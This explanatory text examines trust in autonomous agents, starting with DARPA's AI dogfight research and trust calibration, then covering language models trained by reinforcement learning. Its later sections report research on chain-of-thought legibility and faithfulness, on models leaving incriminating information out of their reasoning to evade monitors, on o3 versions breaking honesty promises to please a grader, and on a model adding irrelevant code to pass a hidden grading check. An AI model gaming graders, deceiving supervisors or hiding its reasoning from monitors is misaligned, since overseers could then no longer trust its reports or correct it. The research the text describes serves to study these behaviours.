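When the agent takes over in a dogfight, the pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm", said Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who studied pilots' trust (Corridor Business Journal, *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*). Researchers therefore wanted to study trust in real aircraft. DARPA (2023) describes flights in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, where cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's decisions, so the AI seemed to the pilot under study to be flying (The War Zone, *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*).

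Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots each take part in live-flight dogfight scenarios, nine in all. The pilots worked on a mission management task while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded three possible signs of trust:

- whether the pilot disconnected the agent
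- how much the pilot checked on it, which they measured by eye tracking
- the pilot's mental workload

These signs could be computed during the flight, and traditional questionnaires supported them as measures of trust. But Highland and colleagues could not yet tell whether a pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low. A pilot who rarely looks up from the other task may be right to trust the agent or may be failing to monitor it.

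Telling these apart requires knowing how good the agent and the pilot are. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, uses three probabilities: P_auto, that the agent will succeed at a task; P_man, that the pilot would succeed by hand; and P_trust, the pilot's own estimate of P_auto. Then

- overtrust is P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- undertrust is P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and the pilot 90 percent. A pilot who estimates the agent's success rate at 95 percent overtrusts it and will hand over a task that the pilot should do. A pilot who estimates it at 85 percent is also mistaken, but correctly keeps control. Under the definition, only mistakes that change who does the task count.

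In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), six test pilot students rated how appropriate an agent's behaviour was in dogfights against adversaries of low, medium and high difficulty. Their ratings varied with the difficulty. Six participants are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that an opinion of the agent formed in easy fights may not carry over to hard ones.

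Taylor's team at the company SoarTech tried to correct miscalibrated trust with cues in a simulated helmet display. Taylor notes that a good display must sometimes lead the pilot to trust the agent less. One cue showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive or defensive, another gave an estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of violent manoeuvres. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute and would help only if it was reliable, and the manoeuvre warning was not fully working. The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to change more slowly than the agent's assessments.

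*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later system that focused on where pilots look and helped them divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while an agent appeared to be in control. With the system, they performed these tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload. The better performance is the more useful finding, because more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little.

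### What overriding every surprise would cost

A pilot without such a display still has their own surprise as one warning sign. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of which surprise the pilot, and its only errors are ten of those 100. The agent is then right 99 percent of the time overall, but only 90 percent of the time when it surprises the pilot.

If ten of a policy's 100 surprising decisions are errors, a pilot who overrides every surprise prevents those ten errors but also loses 90 good decisions. Some of the 90 may have been good because the pilot would not have thought of them.

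Let an error cost L points. When the pilot steps in, suppose the substitute is itself an error with probability q, and otherwise costs 1 point because it is slightly worse than a good decision by the agent. Leaving the agent alone costs 10L. Overriding every surprise costs

100 × [qL + (1 − q)]

The table shows how many points the pilot saves by overriding every surprise. A minus sign means that overriding makes things worse.

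| Cost of an error (L) | Pilot never errs | Pilot errs 5% of the time | Pilot errs 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −50 | −70 | −110 |
| 20 | +100 | +5 | −185 |
| 100 | +900 | +405 | −585 |

When errors do little harm, even a pilot who never makes one should leave the agent in control, because 100 slightly worse decisions do more harm than ten small errors. When errors are serious, overriding the agent helps if the pilot errs less often than it does in these situations, here less than 10 percent of the time. If the pilot errs more often than the agent, overriding becomes a worse choice as errors become more serious. The risk of a fatal error is therefore not in itself a reason to take control.

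The pilot and the agent should also be compared in the specific situation. A pilot who would succeed in 97 percent of all 1,000 decisions is worse than the agent overall. But if the same pilot would succeed in 95 percent of the surprising decisions, relying on the agent in those is overtrust by Taylor's definition.

The example makes the pilot's task easier than it would be in practice, because every error comes with a warning. In practice, some errors would look normal and go unnoticed. Pilots would also need time to think of a substitute, which they may not have in a dogfight.

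Knowing better which surprises to distrust would help a pilot more than habitually overriding them. Suppose some signal picks out 20 of the 100 surprises, including eight of the ten errors. With L at 20 and a pilot who errs 5 percent of the time, overriding only those 20 saves 121 points, while overriding all 100 saves 5.

### Signals that the agent may be wrong

For a single decision, let p be the probability that the agent is making an error. The pilot should step in if

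pL > qL + (1 − q)

Some tools try to estimate something like p, the agent's competence in the current situation. Others estimate L, or how much is at stake.

Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute several measures of what they call interestingness, meaning information that could help people understand an agent's competence. They take the measures from the agent's own networks at every time step:

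| Measure | What it is based on | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The agent's value estimate | It is far from its goal |
| Confidence | How evenly it spreads probability over its actions | It has no clear preference |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the value estimate is changing | Things have suddenly got worse |
| Incongruity | The difference between expected and actual results | The situation is unlike its training |
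| Riskiness | The gap between better and worse actions | A wrong action would be costly |

Confidence is 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy of the action probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

J = −(1 / log n) Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

with n the number of actions. For an agent with four actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of about 0.76. If it splits its probability equally between two actions, confidence falls to 0, and if it spreads it over all four, to −1.

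Incongruity at time t is

rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

divided by the range of rewards in the task. V is the estimated value of a situation. Suppose the agent valued its situation at 0.80, then received no reward and now values it at 0.50. With γ = 0.99 and a reward range of 1, incongruity is 0.495 − 0.80, or about −0.3, so something has gone worse than the agent's estimate implied.

Sequeira and colleagues tried the measures on an agent that fought a battle in *StarCraft II*. Its task was to destroy an enemy building, and it could capture others on the way to gain reinforcements. When they grouped its games by the measures alone, the groups reflected different challenges within the task. The researchers did not test whether the measures help people decide when to step in.

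Low confidence is ambiguous because it can also occur when two actions are both good, as it often did in the Atari agents. More seriously, every measure depends on the agent's own estimates, so an agent that is confident but wrong will not trigger a warning. KataGo failed this way in rare positions.

Simulations can instead provide estimates of what is at stake. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the reward an agent would lose, on average, if it acted at random for the next n steps and then returned to its policy. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to pass a limit the user chooses. If the agent would lose 3 points after two random actions and 10 after three, and the limit is 5, the margin is roughly two.

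Running these simulations during a mission would take too long, so Woods and colleagues run them beforehand and record how the results relate to a quick estimate. This estimate is the agent's predicted reward from following its policy minus its predicted reward after the worst single mistake. During the mission, the system computes only the estimate and looks up the corresponding safety margin in a table.

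They report earlier results from the Atari game Beamrider, in which a person who checked only the 5 percent of moments with the lowest margins could have prevented 47 percent of the agent's losses, assuming the person would have chosen better than the agent. On that assumption, checking one of those moments is about nine times as useful as checking an average one.

Criticality identifies moments when an error would do serious harm, but not whether the agent is making one. A trained agent's mistakes may be less harmful than random actions, or more harmful if they follow a consistent pattern. Woods and colleagues expect people to contribute most where decisions take hours or days, so criticality might be more useful before a dogfight, for deciding which situations an agent should never enter.

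### Does justified trust require an explanation?

None of these tools explains why the agent chose an action. Some researchers think pilots and operators need such explanations. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, treat transparency as a central part of teaming and recommend explainable AI to provide it. The case for requiring explanations can be put in three premises:

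1. Relying on an agent is justified only if the pilot can tell when it is likely to be right.
2. Past performance is a guide only to situations like those already tested, and combat produces others.
3. In a new situation, the pilot needs to know what the agent's choice depends on, which only an explanation can provide.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. One objection to the third is that an explanation is useful only if it is true, and people have to test whether it is. The Ms. Pac-Man viewers who saw saliency maps were often confident that they knew the agent's goal, but they were usually wrong. Requiring an explanation therefore does not remove the need for testing, and a false explanation may be worse than none.

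Defenders can reply that with a good explanation, each test provides more evidence. The explanation of the Sokoban network correctly predicted when the network would choose a longer route, in cases nobody had tried. The third premise requires this kind of prediction, but achieving it took years of work on a small network, and a pilot would need to apply the result within seconds.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust does not require transparency. The article proposes that people who work with opaque systems should regard themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

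1. Trust has several parts, namely whether a partner is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.
2. Testing under many conditions can establish that an opaque system is capable and reliable. If it also holds back whenever a target is unclear or civilians are at risk, people can reasonably call it ethical in a limited sense.
3. People already trust other people and working animals without seeing how they reach their decisions.
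4. That trust comes from familiarity, which handlers can also develop with an AI system.

Wood wants handlers to become familiar with the system by taking part from training onwards, as well as by using it. They would see its mistakes, try to trick it into failing and have a say in its repair. They would then have a better sense of when not to use it, and they would be responsible for what it does.

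An older cockpit system, which takes over when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, gives Wood's view some support. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in it depended on few false alarms, on escape manoeuvres that resembled what pilots would do, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. Pilots learn all of these through experience. But the system has one narrow task, and a policy that attacks head-on at 100 feet fails the second condition because pilots would not fly that way.

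The third premise shows that people trust opaque partners, but not that they are right to. Wood supports the fourth premise by pointing out that owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always better at predicting what the pet will do. In Taylor's terms, familiarity may raise P_trust without bringing it closer to P_auto.

Wood's position is hardest to defend in rare or new situations. A policy that fails in 10 percent of intercepts still has a 6 percent chance of completing 27 in a row, so even a perfect record in the April 2026 tests would rule out only high failure rates. Javorsek cites an estimate that an autonomous car would have to drive 275 million miles to be proven as trustworthy as a human driver. No fighter programme will fly a comparable amount, and simulated hours help only as far as the simulator is accurate.

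Wood accepts that the comparison with animals has related limits. A dog may misbehave out of fear, which a handler can learn to recognise, whereas an AI system may fail because of bad training data or enemy jamming. Networked systems can also spread a failure. If each of 100 dogs has an independent 1 percent chance of disobeying, almost all will obey, but 100 aircraft carrying the same policy may all fail together if they meet a condition that defeats it. After retraining, a handler's experience with the previous version may no longer apply.

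Wood's argument is strongest for conditions that crews have tested heavily, where a pilot can judge the agent by its results. In other conditions, past results are of little use for predicting what the agent will do, and no explanation of a fighter policy is yet good enough to replace them. The safety rules in the 2026 tests do not depend on past results or explanations, because they restrict what the agent may do regardless of its reasons. However, they protect the pilot only against dangers that their writers anticipated.

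## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: reasoning that becomes hard to read

A fighter agent gives its pilot no explanation of its choices, while many language models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. But RL usually rewards only the answer, so this reasoning can become hard to read, and even readable reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

### A language model as a policy

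A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RL terms, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that gives every possible token a probability. The reward comes at the end, when a program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code on test cases. Researchers call training with this kind of reward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

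Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has already learned to predict human text before RL begins, so its first attempts are in ordinary language. It also writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and each token becomes part of the next observation. People can therefore read part of the computation. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

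*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt received an "advantage"

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16. Suppose four attempts are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. A correct attempt in clear English gets the same +1.73 as a correct attempt in a jumble of languages.

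The only other reward was for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. A small penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still move a long way over the course of training.

### Mixed languages and the cost of preventing them

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

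For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It also added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language. If a correct answer earns 1 point, writing 5 percent of the words in another language lowers the total reward by 0.05. That much switching still increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points, so the language reward discourages mixing languages but doesn't prevent it.

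DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but its language stayed consistent with it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from different stages of training on 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and English. The table shows how often the models switched languages at least once on a problem in Chinese.

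| Model | Latest stage of training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% |

None of these models switched languages in more than 0.6 percent of English problems. Models trained with RLVR generally mixed languages more, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed them less than its successor, although DeepSeek had reported the opposite. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may be because they always took the model's most probable token instead of drawing tokens at random.

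Some switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is a single token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. When Li and colleagues blocked all English words, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese, so switching to English sometimes hurt its performance.

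These tests took words away from a model that had learned to use them, so they do not show how well a model trained to reason in one language would do. DeepSeek's experiment comes closer to testing that, and it found only a small loss in performance. Rewarding only the answers doesn't always make a model mix languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a short RL run on a model that had already learned to reason in Greek. With no reward for staying in Greek, the model still did so 98.22 percent of the time, slightly more than before.

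### Why the reward lets language drift

Reasoning that mixes two human languages is only a mild problem, because a bilingual reader can follow it. Models can also give words new meanings or drop grammar, which researchers call language drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example in which a small model, solving a problem about dog grooming, confuses the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog. The paper also reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning in which "Ear illusions" appears as a complete sentence.

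If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the chance of a reward is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible chain of reasoning. Any z that leads to y contributes, whether or not a person could follow it. Sullivan and Koller prove that such a reward puts no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does set a limit.

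They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they infer that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable without hurting performance. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 percent of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but answers correctly 99 percent of the time. Its drift is

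0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.2

If its accuracy rises to 99.99 percent, the drift rises to 3.0, even though the wording of the reasoning hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a chain of reasoning used to lead to a wrong answer and now leads to the right one, its meaning must have changed. That is plausible for problems that people usually get wrong, but less so when people reason soundly and make a mistake at the last step. The theorem also doesn't establish how much drift a useful level of accuracy requires.

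Their experiments test the narrower idea that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving a task. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either with RLVR or by imitating written solutions, with five runs of each. They then gave parts of each chain of reasoning, without the question, to three other small models, which had to guess the answer it was leading to. In a second test, the readers were models from the other runs of the same kind. A negative score in the table means the RLVR models' reasoning was harder to follow than the reasoning of the models trained by imitation.

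| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Score with other models as readers | Score with sibling runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The first column of percentages includes cases where the model gave the right answer but then kept writing. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, so training mainly taught it to stop after answering, and its reasoning stayed readable. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for models trained on the same problems from the same starting point. Each run apparently developed its own habits, much as Hanabi agents develop private conventions in self-play. A model may therefore be poor at monitoring the reasoning of another model trained in the same way.

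Results from three small models and one set of easy problems are limited evidence about the largest systems. They are still consistent with the idea that drift occurs when models learn new skills, which is when developers have the most reason to use RL.

### How legible are larger models?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no illegible reasoning in five large models working on difficult problems in science, mathematics and visual reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

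| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

To check the scoring, Emmons and colleagues scrambled some chains of thought, for example by encoding them or replacing words with nonsense, and the legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50 percent. However, they scored reasoning only from problems the models had solved, so the figures exclude reasoning that led to wrong answers. They also used a language model to do the scoring, and it may be able to follow text that a person could not.

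Reasoning models look less legible when judged by whether a weaker reader can use their reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) collected 84,396 chains from 12 models and measured how much weaker models' accuracy improved as they received more of each chain. The leading open models did relatively poorly on this test. A chain can also be too long to supervise even when each sentence is legible. In interviews reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users described long chains as repetitive and badly organised, and some gave up on following the logic and looked up the facts elsewhere.

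Illegible text in a model's reasoning sometimes seems to help the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing such text from the reasoning of frontier models made performance considerably worse, although this doesn't mean that the text had a meaning anyone could translate. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested filler text with no relevant meaning, such as counting or placeholder Latin. Placeholder Latin raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B at multiplying four-digit numbers by 3.5 percentage points, presumably because the extra tokens gave the network more computation, much as pacing does for the Sokoban agent. After RL on the same task, filler no longer helped significantly.

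Researchers disagree about whether drift will get worse. One participant in the online discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* compares the odd text in o3, an OpenAI model, to private notes in a shorthand that has evolved over time. Another expects such text to become rarer if it is less efficient than English, because companies and good training methods would favour the more efficient option. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) suggests the outcome depends on what the reward includes. Models rewarded for short reasoning wrote in a clipped style, such as "cosine even, sine odd", but most of the ordinary language returned when the researchers went back to rewarding accuracy.

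### Does the reasoning state the true cause of the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A common way to test this is to add a hint to the prompt. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, the model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask again, adding a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a random option that the model did not choose. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

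The same paper warns against relying on that last step. A model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, and reasoning that leaves out the hint may still have contributed to the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which researchers altered the reasoning of Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them or inserting mistakes. If inserting a serious mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

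Models trained to reason seem to do better on such tests, but they are not reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints. Some models justified answers that really came from a consistent bias, and some solved problems with plainly illogical shortcuts.

In mathematics, a program can check whether the written steps support the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) did this for artificial school problems of increasing length:

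| Operations needed | Correct answer with valid reasoning | Share of correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 39.7% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, the model was right about 58 percent of the time, but nearly a third of those correct answers had no valid argument behind them. A reward based only on the final answer would fully reward them anyway. This model learned from written solutions, so invalid reasoning is not unique to RL. Training on clean solutions also made the model more accurate on unfamiliar problems, so written steps can help a model even when they don't form a valid argument.

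A model may also learn to leave information out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Most of the warning signs came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show its capabilities rather than its usual behavior.

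### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to predict what the grader (the automated process that scores its output) will reward and do that. As in goal misgeneralisation, both lead to the same behaviour until what users want differs from what the grader rewards. More varied training tasks may not separate the two, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also scores well on the new tasks.

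Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created the conflict by changing what models believed. They took versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have worked less well, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

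Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was very honest when it believed honesty earned the reward, so testing it only under that condition would have made it look trustworthy.

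The researchers also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the increase varied by task. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

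Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed only part of this. In separate tests of two o3 versions, the models wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. So a model acted to please the grader without writing about it in at least 7 percent of transcripts. The experiment with invented documents changes the suspected cause and measures the effect, so it does not depend on what a model writes. Researchers used the same method when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

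These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the model OpenAI released. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other aim.

### A result that anyone can check

People can sometimes rely on a model's output without reading its reasoning. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's language model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two points that are very close together cannot land on the same spot. The conjecture was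 that this holds for any two points, however far apart they are.

The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as a short calculation confirms. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map therefore sends two different points to the same point, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and in all higher ones.

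The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to check. He says that the formulas nevertheless look like "a massive miracle", because a determinant that could have had more than a thousand varying terms turns out to be constant. A brute-force search is highly unlikely to find such a map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

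Understanding why the counterexample works took longer, though its correctness does not depend on that understanding. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They could account for which terms appear in the formulas but not for the coefficients. Tao explains geometrically why several points can share an image. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different linear factors can arise from three such pairs. He still cannot fully explain in geometric terms why one step works.

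The check is easy because a single such map refutes the conjecture that none exists. "Move 37 was the best move" is much harder to check, because it concerns every other move and every possible reply. Most decisions in a shared task are also hard to check in this way. A pilot can't fly the agent's turn, see how the fight ends, then go back and try a different one. A good result doesn't prove that the decision was good, since it may be due to luck or to the partner. Whether a Hanabi hint is good depends on who receives it. And while a false counterexample wastes a few minutes of mathematicians' time, a bad decision in the air may do its damage before anyone can check it.

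Computer programs fall between these cases, because people can run tests on code they do not understand. But tests cover only what their writers thought of, and a model can write code just to pass them. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file checked for it. Nobody could cheat the Jacobian check this way, because any map that passes it is a counterexample.
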